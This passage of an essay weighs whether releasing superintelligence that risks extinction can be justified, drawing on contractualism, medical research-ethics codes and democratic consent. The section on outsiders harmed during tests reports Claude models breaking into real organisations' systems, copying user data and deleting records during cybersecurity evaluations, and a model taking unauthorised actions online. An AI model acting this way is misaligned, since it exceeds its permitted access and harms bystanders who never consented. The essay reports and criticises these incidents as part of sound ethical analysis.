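In the second case, a million children have a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg of every child. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, but any child it failed to protect would die. Ex post contractualists seem forced to choose the first vaccine, since about a thousand children would die under the second and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Most people would choose the second, which gives every child better prospects.

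The same disagreement arises over road repairs. Ex ante, everyone gives up 21 minutes of life expectancy to save ten hours of driving, so nobody can reasonably object. Ex post, about ten people will die so that others can avoid a slower drive. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, examines a similar problem with air travel, where debris occasionally falls on people who never fly. He thinks ex post contractualism is less restrictive than its critics suppose. He also argues that if a victim's objection is discounted to one in a million, as on the ex ante view, it is hard to explain why the victim deserves full compensation and not a millionth of it.

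Extinction removes most of the difference between the ex ante and ex post views. The ex post view usually protects an unlucky few whose existence everyone can foresee, but with extinction either nobody dies or everybody does. An ex post contractualist must therefore discount everyone's objection by the chance that the disaster never happens, which gives much the same result as the ex ante calculation. The views differ more over a system that is certain to kill 1% of humanity. Each person would face the same chance of death as under a 1% risk of extinction, but the developers would know that 80 million people were about to die. This helps explain why Bostrom's online critic found a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so much worse than a 97% risk of killing everyone.

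Steuwer defends a third position, objective ex ante contractualism, which distinguishes real chance from ignorance. In one of his cases, a government can stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen in two ways. In the first, a Florida man, Bob Johnson, will lose his leg. The second will spread dust over 40 million Californians and kill one of them, who has an unknown genetic weakness. Steuwer argues that this Californian's objection outweighs Johnson's because the dust is certain to kill him or her. If a random roulette wheel in the sky picked the victim instead, no particular Californian would be certain to die. Each could object only to a one-in-40-million chance of death, and the government could spare Johnson's leg.

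A 30% estimate of extinction risk from AI at least partly reflects ignorance. If the system's design already contains a fatal flaw, everyone may be in the position of the Californian with the genetic weakness, but if it doesn't, no one may have a serious objection. The government in Steuwer's case knows that the dust will kill someone, whereas an AI company doesn't know whether its system will kill anyone. His distinction is clear, but the company can't observe the objective risk, so it has to act on its own estimate.

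### How close contractualism comes to the sum

When a gamble improves everyone's prospects, ex ante contractualists have no individual objection to consider. If a successful launch gives each person 1,400 years of life and the risk of extinction is 50%, someone with 70 years left can expect 700 by going ahead. Measured in years of life, the launch is good for everyone, so contractualists would approve a 50% risk of human extinction. Bostrom's formula gives much the same result.

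When some people lose, contractualists compare the strongest objections on each side. In the example with 20 extra years, the twenty-year-old stands to lose 7 expected years if the launch goes ahead, and the person with 12 years left stands to lose 10.4 if it does not. The older person's objection is stronger, so the test favours launching. The two objections are equally strong at a risk of 32.8%, almost exactly the break-even risk for the average person. This test can also disagree with a sum of everyone's expected gains and losses. If nearly everyone had 70 years left and only one person had 12, the sum would favour waiting, but the strongest single objection would still favour launching.

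Contractualists also have to consider the alternatives to an immediate launch. Suppose ten years of safety research would halve the risk to 15%. The twenty-year-old could then expect 78 years instead of 63, and the person with 12 years left could expect 28.7 instead of 22.4, so both would rather wait. Someone with two years left would not live to see the delayed launch and would lose 13.4 expected years. The twenty-year-old would lose slightly more from an immediate launch, 15 years, so a contractualist would wait.

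Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it would permit rules that improve everyone's prospects beforehand but end up harming a few people terribly. A rule that forced a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, since the new treatments could save far more people than the experiments harmed. It would still be wrong to force those people to take part. Suikkanen suggests counting both the harm that people eventually suffer and the risk they had to live under. On his view, people unharmed by a reckless launch can still object to it.

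### Choosing for someone else

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, an AI developer is like the surgeon, except that the developer also bears the risk. A surgeon who operated on a patient against the patient's wishes would wrong him even if the odds were excellent and the patient recovered.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept for a longer life. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) examines the view that people who choose for others should adopt the others' attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise be cautious. A developer who followed this view would give extra weight to the worst outcome, and would need much better odds than a patient risking his own life.

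Developers might appeal to hypothetical consent by arguing that any rational person would agree to the launch. Simmons objects to such appeals, and this one also doesn't specify which rational person it means. The person with 12 years left would agree to a 30% risk and the twenty-year-old would refuse, and neither would be making a mistake.

One could ask instead what someone would choose without knowing her own age. She would expect 42 years with the launch and 40 without it, so she would probably agree. But she reaches that answer by averaging over everyone, which is the calculation that the appeal to consent was supposed to improve on. Critics of ex ante contractualism similarly argue that people who reason behind such a veil of ignorance are no longer considering each person separately.

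Hypothetical consent is most useful when people cannot say whether they consent. Doctors who treat an unconscious accident victim, for example, have to guess what she would want. Most adults threatened by an AI launch could answer for themselves, even if collecting billions of answers would be difficult. Young children could not, but a developer who asked what they would rationally accept would have a reason to wait, because children have the most years to lose.

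### Curran on small risks to many people

Contractualists protect Jones from the football fans by refusing to add up small objections. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2025) argues that the same refusal leaves people with little protection against catastrophes. She is arguing against longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is often the most important thing people can do.

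In her main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. That would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the operation. But each citizen's chance of survival would rise by only one in two million, while each patient's would rise from nothing to near certainty. If Arthur compares how much each individual stands to gain, he must pay for the operation.

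Looking at outcomes doesn't strengthen the citizens' objections either. If each citizen faced an independent risk, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people, and he could explain his choice to the patients by pointing to those 50. If the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, the research would almost certainly save nobody and would have a tiny chance of saving 100 million, so there is no outcome in which it saves 50. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's objection by 99.99995%.

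Some philosophers allow lesser harms to be added together only if they are serious enough compared with the greater one. On this view, ten people's quadriplegia can outweigh one person's death, but no number of headaches can. Curran replies that a tiny risk of death is more like a headache. A man who sees a child choking on the other side of a road ought to cross and help, even if crossing carries a very small risk to his own life. If he may not put that risk ahead of the child's life, she argues, then a million people with equally small risks may not do so together. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches a similar conclusion about charity, favouring mosquito nets for poor people over small reductions in the risk of extinction.

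Arthur is deciding whether to reduce a risk, while an AI company is deciding whether to create one, which many people would judge more strictly. Curran's argument also depends on how small the change in risk is. A launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone gives each person a very serious objection, even without adding different people's objections together. But an AI company could say that its rivals would soon release a similar system anyway, so its own launch barely changes anyone's chance of being killed. Curran holds that the size of the change matters, however high the risk was to begin with. On that reasoning, a dozen companies could together create a large risk while each gave the rest of the world only a weak objection.

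Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million. The government can either make the city safe, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or treat one dying man, Donald. Her argument seems to favour Donald, which many readers will take as a reason to reject contractualism. Curran admits that this is hard to accept and offers contractualists two replies. First, a whole programme of disaster protection is very likely to save somebody eventually, even if each project probably won't. Second, some measures, such as evacuation planning, work so reliably that they will save lives whenever the disaster comes.

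Curran also sees weaknesses in judging whole programmes. It is unclear what to do about a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, and a useless project could gain approval by joining a useful programme. She doubts that either defence would cover most attempts to protect people in the very distant future, because nobody can control events so far ahead. Testing an AI system before next month's release seems much closer to evacuation planning, provided the tests work.

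Another reply is to compare the harms first and discount for probability afterwards. Death from an AI catastrophe is as bad as death from disease, so the citizens' objections could be added together and could outweigh the patients'. Curran objects that this method would forbid airlines from flying over a remote island with one inhabitant, however many hours the route saved and however unlikely a crash, because a shorter journey is trivial compared with a death. Karri Heikkinen agrees that the conflict is real and thinks longtermists would do better to attack such moral views than to adjust their own. Curran leaves open the possibility that no consistent theory can both protect people like Jones and allow governments to guard against catastrophes.

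### The case for adding up

Defenders of aggregation can draw support from Curran's result. Suppose an AI launch would certainly save one dying patient but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is Häggström's figure. The patient's objection to holding back is a million times stronger than any other individual's objection to the launch, so someone who refuses to add up objections across people would have to approve it. A contractualist could answer that killing is worse than failing to save, but would have to count it as more than a million times worse to reject the launch. Aggregation sensibly rejects the launch without that assumption, because 8,000 expected deaths outweigh one life saved.

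A strict right against risk can do just as much harm. A factory might make medicine that saves 5,000 people a year, while its fumes give each of 1,000 neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. The factory would kill about one neighbour every thousand years. If the right let any single neighbour close it, 5,000 people would die each year to spare 1,000 others a risk that most of them would never notice. Each of the 5,000 is also a separate person, with as much reason to want to live as the neighbour who objects.

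Bostrom answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by remarking that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the present as safe, since people also die during a delay. But the AI company's actions would cause the deaths from a failed launch, whereas they do not cause the deaths from cancer during a delay.

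How much this matters depends on the size of the benefit. In the example with 20 extra years, the average person has a 70% chance of gaining 20 years, an expected gain of 14 years, and a 30% chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 12. If taking a year from someone counts a fifth more than giving one, the launch is no longer worthwhile. If success leaves the average person with 1,400 years to live, the expected gain is 952 years and the expected loss is still 12, so taking a year would have to count about 80 times as much as giving one before the launch stopped being worthwhile.

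## The rules for experiments on people, applied to AI releases

Doctors who test new treatments also have to weigh gains for many people against harm to a few, and for a long time they mostly made that judgment themselves. Since 1947, codes of research ethics have required researchers to show that the likely benefit justifies the risk, and to respect limits that no amount of benefit can override.

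### What the codes require

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) comes from the judgment against Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judges noted that defenders of human experiments appeal to results "for the good of society" that no other method could provide. The Code keeps part of this aggregate benefit argument by requiring that an experiment promise useful results and that its risk not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. But its first rule makes each subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Other rules let subjects quit when they feel unable to continue, and require the scientist to stop if injury or death seems likely.

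The Code also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except "perhaps" when the researchers are also subjects. Even then, the consent rule still applies. A doctor who takes a dangerous drug himself may not give it to a stranger without asking. So even if AI developers qualify for the exception because human extinction would include them, they would still need other people's consent.

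In the United States, the main scandal was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government researchers observed hundreds of poor black men with the disease from 1932 to 1972 and withheld effective treatment long after it became available. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission, which drew three principles from such cases in *The Belmont Report* (1979). Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose subjects fairly. The commission accepted that benefits to other people can sometimes justify a subject's risk, as long as researchers protect the subject's rights. A healthy woman may therefore volunteer to test a risky vaccine for the sake of others, but researchers may not force her to take part.

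The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last revised in October 2024, combines the two kinds of requirement in the same way. A study's importance must outweigh its risks and burdens, but the search for knowledge may never take precedence over participants' rights and interests. Participants can withdraw at any time without reprisal. An independent committee with at least one member of the general public must approve the study in advance and can suspend it later. Researchers may consult community representatives, but they may not enrol a competent adult who has not freely agreed.

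These rules all still apply in public health emergencies. A researcher cannot drop the consent rule by pointing out how many people a disease kills each day. Some defenders of fast AI release argue from daily deaths in the same way.

American researchers with government funding must follow the Common Rule, a federal regulation from 1991. Its approval criteria, reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, require review boards to check that a study's risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge gained. Under the same criteria, boards should ignore the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. A board would therefore be following the rule if it ignored the risk that a study might help someone build a more dangerous AI system years later.

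### Equipoise and the requirements of Emanuel and colleagues

Many medical trials assign treatments at random, so some patients get the worse treatment. ISIS-2, a heart attack trial published in 1988, randomly assigned 17,187 patients to receive a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither. Within five weeks, 13.2% of the patients who received neither drug had died of heart or circulatory disease, compared with 8.0% of those who received both. If doctors had known this beforehand, they could not have justified withholding the drugs.

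Equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which option is better for the patients, makes such a trial acceptable. In the philosopher Benjamin Freedman's version, an individual doctor may prefer one treatment as long as experts disagree about which is better.

A company can't use equipoise to justify releasing very powerful AI, even though experts also disagree about whether a release would do more good than harm. Equipoise only determines which options doctors may offer to patients who take part in a trial. It doesn't entitle doctors to enrol anyone else. A trial also compares groups of patients, which gradually resolves the uncertainty, whereas a worldwide release has no comparison group. And disagreement among experts doesn't mean that the odds are even or the stakes equal. If half of all experts expected a new drug to shorten colds and the other half expected it to kill, no ethics committee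 would approve the trial.

Equipoise is only part of what makes a trial ethical. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues list eight requirements, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) discusses in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*:

- partnership with the community involved
- value to society
- scientific validity
- fair selection of participants
- a favourable balance of risks and benefits
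- independent review
- informed consent
- respect for participants throughout the study

Emanuel and colleagues consider each requirement necessary and the eight together sufficient, so a very large benefit could not make up for a missing review. They treat scientific validity as an ethical matter because a badly designed trial exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. The same criticism would apply to an AI company that released a risky system and didn't track what happened.

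### New technology as a social experiment

Engineers often cannot learn in a laboratory how a new technology will affect society. In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation and called for the informed consent of the people affected. Where engineers could not readily identify those people, a group with similar interests and exposure to the risk could consent on their behalf.

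Van de Poel accepts the comparison. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks, so an AI model with unfamiliar abilities is experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. But like Häggström, he rejects the requirement of individual consent because it would give everyone a veto. In a drug trial, one patient can refuse while another accepts, but the neighbours of a nuclear power station all face the same risk of a meltdown.

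Martin and Schinzinger's representative group doesn't solve this problem. Requiring unanimity gives each member a veto again, and van de Poel doubts that a majority decision still counts as informed consent. He also doubts that anyone can be properly informed about an unknown risk, because the information a rational person would need may not exist yet.

He therefore starts from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. He examines how the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule applied these principles, then adapts the principles into 16 conditions for new technology. He replaces individual consent with approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". The people exposed must also be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. Since a majority could vote to sacrifice a minority, he adds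 protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for any irreversible harm.

Van de Poel's condition about benefits requires only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit to society. He avoids a ratio of risks to benefits because calculating one requires fairly accurate knowledge of both, which people lack about experimental technology. Bostrom's formula, by contrast, can't be used without a probability of catastrophe.

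This makes the benefit condition usable under deep uncertainty but very easy to meet. A new spelling checker with a 1% chance of killing everyone would meet it, because people could reasonably expect the checker to improve their spelling. All the protection against such risks therefore has to come from the other 15 conditions.

### A staged release under van de Poel's conditions

Suppose a company plans to release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, to 10,000 selected users, then to a million customers, and then to everyone. The table applies the remaining conditions to this plan.

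| Conditions | What a staged release can achieve | What happens in an irreversible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and scaling up | The company tests the model in isolation first, then adds users and abilities gradually | A model that escapes human control can harm people far beyond its first users |
| Monitoring and stopping | Named staff watch for harm and can switch the model off | The first clear sign of danger may come too late |
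| Information | Users learn about test results, known dangers and remaining doubts | Nobody can warn people about a danger that nobody has foreseen |
| Approval | A democratically authorised body approves each stage | Approval is still possible beforehand, but one country's body cannot speak for the rest of the world |
| Withdrawal | Users can stop using the model and delete their data | People who never used the model cannot escape its effects |
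| Fair distribution | The company protects children and shares the benefits widely | Everyone loses their life, including people who had received no benefit |
| Reversibility | The company repairs damage or pays compensation | Nobody can undo the harm, and after extinction nobody remains to compensate |

Scaling up in stages works best for harms that affect users one at a time. If a model gives one user in 2,000 dangerously wrong medical advice, about five of the first 10,000 users will receive it, and a company that monitors them carefully has a good chance of noticing. If the company had released the model to 100 million people at once, 50,000 would have received the advice. A harm that affects one user in a million would probably not appear in the first stage, but the company might catch it in the second. If humans lost control of a model, the number of victims would no longer depend on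 the number of users, and a release to a dozen testers might be enough to put everyone at risk.

Stopping a release is also easier at some stages than at others. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall every copy once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, doubts that early warnings will necessarily lead to better models, because developers cannot correct a large language model as easily as they can redesign a toaster. An organisation that only pays for access to another company's model cannot change it. Once these organisations depend on the model, withdrawing it becomes expensive.

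Users may be able to leave by closing an account, but Mollen points out that leaving is much harder when an employer or a government office adopts the system. The farmer in Malawi who has never had an account cannot leave this way.

Approval is the easiest condition for a company to meet, but companies usually don't meet it. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, international medical research needs approval from ethics committees in both the sponsoring and host countries. By analogy, a release that endangered the whole world would need approval in almost every country.

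Failing some of these conditions doesn't automatically rule out a release. Van de Poel treats them as prima facie obligations, which stronger moral reasons can override, and he rejects their use as a checklist. An AI company that offered curing diseases as such a reason would have to show that the cures outweigh a possible catastrophe, which requires knowledge of risks and benefits that van de Poel says is usually missing.

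Van de Poel might also object to applying his framework to extinction. He warns that frightening but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet, distract people from more important problems. Mollen suggests that concerns about superintelligence may be another example. By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were raising these concerns, which makes them harder to dismiss but doesn't make them true. In any case, van de Poel recommends moving in small steps mainly to avoid large-scale harm, of which extinction is the most extreme case.

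### Testing on the public without ethics review

Companies cannot realistically keep AI systems in the laboratory until they are known to be safe. Mollen argues that laboratory tests may look only for abilities developers already know about, and that the results may not hold in a school or a hospital. Large models can also develop abilities that smaller versions lacked. Companies therefore need to study their systems in real use, but the people involved may not know they are part of a test. Researchers may be tempted to work where oversight is weakest, and companies may keep what they learn to themselves.

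Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal mechanism for considering potential harms. Regulators sometimes propose to test AI in a "sandbox", a controlled setting where they can watch a new product in use. Taylor doubts this can work for systems that companies are already building into everyday software, because it is unclear where the sandbox ends. She also objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety even though they are the subjects of the experiment. She wants the debate to move from AI safety to AI legitimacy.

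The gap in oversight exists partly because the rules depend on who funds the research. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the regulations based on the Belmont Report cover government research and do not bind industry. A university researcher who wants to study how ten people respond to a chatbot usually needs approval from a review board, while a company can run a similar study on millions of users without it. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) finds no meaningful difference between the two that would justify this. He adds that when universities and companies work together, the partner with fewer obligations can do the work that would otherwise need review.

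University review also has gaps, because boards consider risks to human subjects but not risks to society, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*. Many boards decline to review studies of algorithms. The team created a separate panel at Stanford University to consider these wider risks, and an AI funding programme released grants only after researchers had completed the panel's review. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again.

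The Stanford panel had influence because researchers wanted the grants. An AI company that pays for its own research has no such reason to submit to review unless the law, its investors or its customers require it.

### Outsiders harmed during tests

Safety tests can themselves put people at risk who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident. In one of the four, a model copied a real company's user data and deleted records.

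The organisations could neither consent nor withdraw, because they didn't know about the tests. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only after finding more test records in August.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day it saw signs of the problem, as the Nuremberg Code's duty to stop would require. But it had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Its monitoring had missed the intrusions for months, and its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

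The intrusions were far from catastrophic, and Anthropic believes properly isolating the tests would have prevented them. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate. That is useful, but an ethics committee would have examined the plans before the tests began and could have asked how anyone knew the models were cut off from the internet.

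The Common Rule might not have helped even if it had bound Anthropic. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. Anthropic was studying its models, so the organisations were bystanders, and a review board could have concluded that the tests involved no human subjects.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions online. A government institute has a better claim than a company to act for the British public, but the people at the other end of the connection had not agreed to the test, and some could have been in other countries.

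### Whether a product release is an experiment

An AI company could reply that none of these codes apply because selling a product is not research. The Belmont Report supports this by defining research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. It adds that a procedure does not become research merely by being new. The commission also declined to make policy on social experiments and left that to a later body.

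The reply is weaker as a moral defence. Research has stricter rules than ordinary treatment partly because a doctor treats patients for their own good, whereas a researcher may expose them to risk for the good of others. An AI company that endangers people who don't use its products is more like the researcher. Drug companies also sell products, but regulators still require ethics review of their clinical trials.

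Mollen reports an objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who considers it essentially irrelevant whether a technology is a social experiment. One way to understand the objection is that if a company wrongs people by exposing them to an unknown danger, it does so whether or not the release is called an experiment. Other critics complain that if every new technology is an experiment, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

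Peterson has a point, since calling a release an experiment cannot make it wrong. The comparison is still useful because medicine has spent decades working out how to protect people from researchers who believe in their own projects. AI regulators can start from its committees, stopping rules and consent procedures. Mollen avoids the dispute by setting aside the idea of technology as a social experiment. He relies only on the narrower claim that companies test their systems on people, which is hard to deny.

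### Lives lost to ethics review

Some patients die while waiting for treatments that ethics review delays. Critics of ethics review argue that elaborate consent procedures in the United States slowed recruitment for the ISIS-2 heart attack trial. Given together, the two drugs it tested prevented about 52 deaths for every 1,000 patients. If 100,000 patients a year would have received both, each month of delay led to about 430 preventable deaths. It is much harder to establish how many months, if any, the consent rules added.

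The same argument arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, some researchers proposed testing vaccines faster through challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately expose healthy volunteers to the virus. Thousands of people offered to take part. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable cure for volunteers who became seriously ill and knew little about the long-term effects. When British researchers exposed the first 36 volunteers in 2021, about half became infected and none became seriously ill. But vaccines tested in ordinary trials were already in use, so it is unclear how much time an earlier challenge trial would have saved.

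These cases are a good reason to make review faster, for example by setting deadlines and keeping a committee on call for emergencies, but a much weaker reason to do without consent. The challenge volunteers complained that cautious officials were stopping them from taking a risk they had chosen, whereas most people exposed to the risks of AI did not choose those risks. The British researchers also quarantined their volunteers so they would not infect anyone else.

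### When researchers may proceed without consent

Research ethics does not always require consent. Emergency doctors need to know which treatments work on unconscious patients, who cannot agree to a trial. The World Medical Association allows such research if the study requires patients with the condition that prevents consent, and if it is likely to benefit those patients or involves only minimal risk and burden. Researchers must ask a legal representative for consent. If none is available and the study cannot wait, they may proceed only with an ethics committee's approval, and they must seek consent to continue as soon as the patient or a representative can give it.

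An AI company that believed Bostrom's more hopeful figures could claim that a launch would probably benefit everyone it endangered. The launch would still fail the other tests, because most adults can give or refuse consent themselves and no ethics committee has approved the plan. The Declaration of Helsinki lets a committee waive consent where asking everyone would be impractical, but only for research on stored data and biological samples.

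## Democratic consent and what surveys of the public show

If an AI company asked all eight billion people for permission to launch a superintelligence and only one in ten million refused, a rule of individual consent would let any one of those 800 people veto the launch. But according to Häggström, Hansson thinks no weaker requirement should be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals no right to opt out.

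A veto also favours the status quo. A healthy man who objects to the launch can stop it, but a dying woman who objects to the delay cannot end it, even though she may die waiting. If she had a veto too, the rule would forbid both launching and not launching. Some people will therefore have to live with a decision they oppose, and somebody needs the authority to make it.

### Authority without unanimity

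The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases that authority on equality. People disagree about how to run the world they share, and everyone's judgment is fallible and biased towards their own interests. Giving everyone an equal vote publicly treats them as equals, and anyone who overrides the result puts their own judgment above everybody else's. A company that launched after losing a vote would be putting its judgment above everybody else's even if it was right about the odds. In Christiano's view, a majority loses its authority when it denies some people their equal standing, for example by taking away their vote or their basic liberties.

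Christiano also proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out the means. Citizens could then decide how much risk a cure for cancer is worth, and engineers could estimate how much risk a launch would carry, though they can't do this reliably under deep uncertainty.

Estlund asks experts who claim the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks democratic procedures have authority because they tend to do better than chance, and because every reasonable citizen can accept that they do. He also argues that refusing to consent sometimes has no effect. If a flight attendant tells passengers to help the injured after a plane crash, a passenger who refuses to accept her authority still has to help, because that refusal is wrong.

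It is hard to see why people would be wrong to refuse an AI launch that might kill them and their children, even if it could save millions of lives, unless the chance of their dying is tiny. An AI company might say they are as wrong as someone who refuses to help the flight attendant, but the flight attendant asks only for an hour of help.

Rawls required public justification for political power. He argued that this power is legitimate when governments use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. Citizens do not have to agree with each decision, so someone who loses a vote is still bound by it. On the most important questions, though, he thought officials should give reasons that people of different religions and philosophies could accept. They could cite curing disease as a reason to deploy risky AI, but not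 a belief that humanity is destined to create its successors. Rawls's test can't settle whether curing disease justifies a 5% risk of extinction.

### Who gets a vote

These theories mostly assume a group of citizens who already share a state. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a town votes to dump waste in a river, people downstream have a complaint even if everyone in the town voted for it.

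Critics object that the principle is circular, since nobody knows whom a decision will affect until the voters have made it. The political theorist Robert Goodin replied that the vote should go to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would include nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. An electorate that large would be absurd for a parking tax but correct for a risk of human extinction, though it would still leave out future generations, who cannot vote.

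No existing government has a mandate from humanity as a whole. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a bare majority of them is about 2% of humanity. Even if Congress authorised the launch of a risky AI system after an exemplary democratic debate, people in Brazil or Indonesia would be exposed to the risk without having had a say.

A treaty would bring in other countries, but it would represent people very unevenly. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. Many governments that would sign the treaty were never freely elected. Voters in the United States, the country with the most say, are also divided on international coordination. In a poll of 1,002 registered voters that Fox News (2026) commissioned in May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% preferred that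 it act independently, a difference too small to establish a majority with a sample of that size.

### Häggström's demand and Barnett's reply

In his 2025 paper, Häggström calls for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. He argues that superintelligence, even without a catastrophe, would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust to do that to people without their democratic consent.

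In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He objects that Bostrom's paper on optimal timing leaves out consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. Bostrom can fairly answer that he was calculating what would be good for people, and that they need such an estimate before deciding whether to consent, as a patient does before surgery. The omission would matter more if politicians or companies treated Bostrom's results as permission, which is what Häggström fears.

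If the solid majority in Häggström's standard means 60%, a launch would still expose 3.2 billion people who had not agreed to it. A world vote would need the help of China's government, which does not hold free national elections for its own 1.4 billion people. It is also unclear when to hold the vote, because if companies reach superintelligence through a long series of slightly better models, no single release may look important enough for a referendum.

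A more basic objection is that collective consent makes no sense as a test. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett raised it on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2025, in the discussion of his *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had said that a substantial risk of violent disempowerment could be acceptable if people broadly consented to it. Barnett replied that individuals can consent to specific circumstances, but that society never consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. He prefers to weigh costs and benefits, and he thinks the benefits of faster progress significantly outweigh the risk for people now alive.

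The history is right, but farming spread over thousands of years through countless separate choices. No one knew where planting wheat would lead or could have put it to a vote. A few identifiable people are now deciding whether to build superintelligence, and several of them have described the danger in public. The possible harm is also greater, since a failed harvest never threatened to kill everyone on Earth. Barnett concedes elsewhere that our ancestors had less insight into their choice than we have into ours, but adds that they made it anyway and that it turned out well overall. It did, but the taxi driver who lands safely across the canal could also point to a good outcome, and that wouldn't show that the risk was justified.

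Societies sometimes make such choices together. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Barnett is right that nobody could require a vote on every important invention, since that would have delayed the printing press and the internet. Häggström could meet this objection by requiring collective consent only when identifiable people knowingly take an irreversible risk with everyone's lives. That rule would require a vote before a launch of superintelligence, though it would not have required one for agriculture.

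### Panels of ordinary citizens

Greenblatt then asked Barnett to imagine 100 randomly chosen English speakers who spend several months questioning experts and reading before deciding how much risk to accept for faster AI. Barnett guessed that they would defer to mainstream experts and recommend roughly the current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation. He doubted that even a recommendation to pause would change his mind. He argued that a few months of study is too short and that we rightly leave vaccine policy to people with doctorates.

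Experts' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them estimate the risk, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk other people should run, because training in computer science doesn't teach them how much other people value a longer life.

Panels of this kind have already met. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world deliberated on climate change. A panel this small is better at producing considered reasons than at measuring public opinion, which Ireland measured with its referendum. The margin of error for 100 randomly chosen people is about ten percentage points, so a 55 to 45 vote would be weak evidence of what the whole world would choose after the same months of study.

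### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and politically they range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

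Lifting the ban requires both scientific agreement and public support. The text does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or who judges whether there is enough public support.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published with the Statement, reports a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The poll first gave respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

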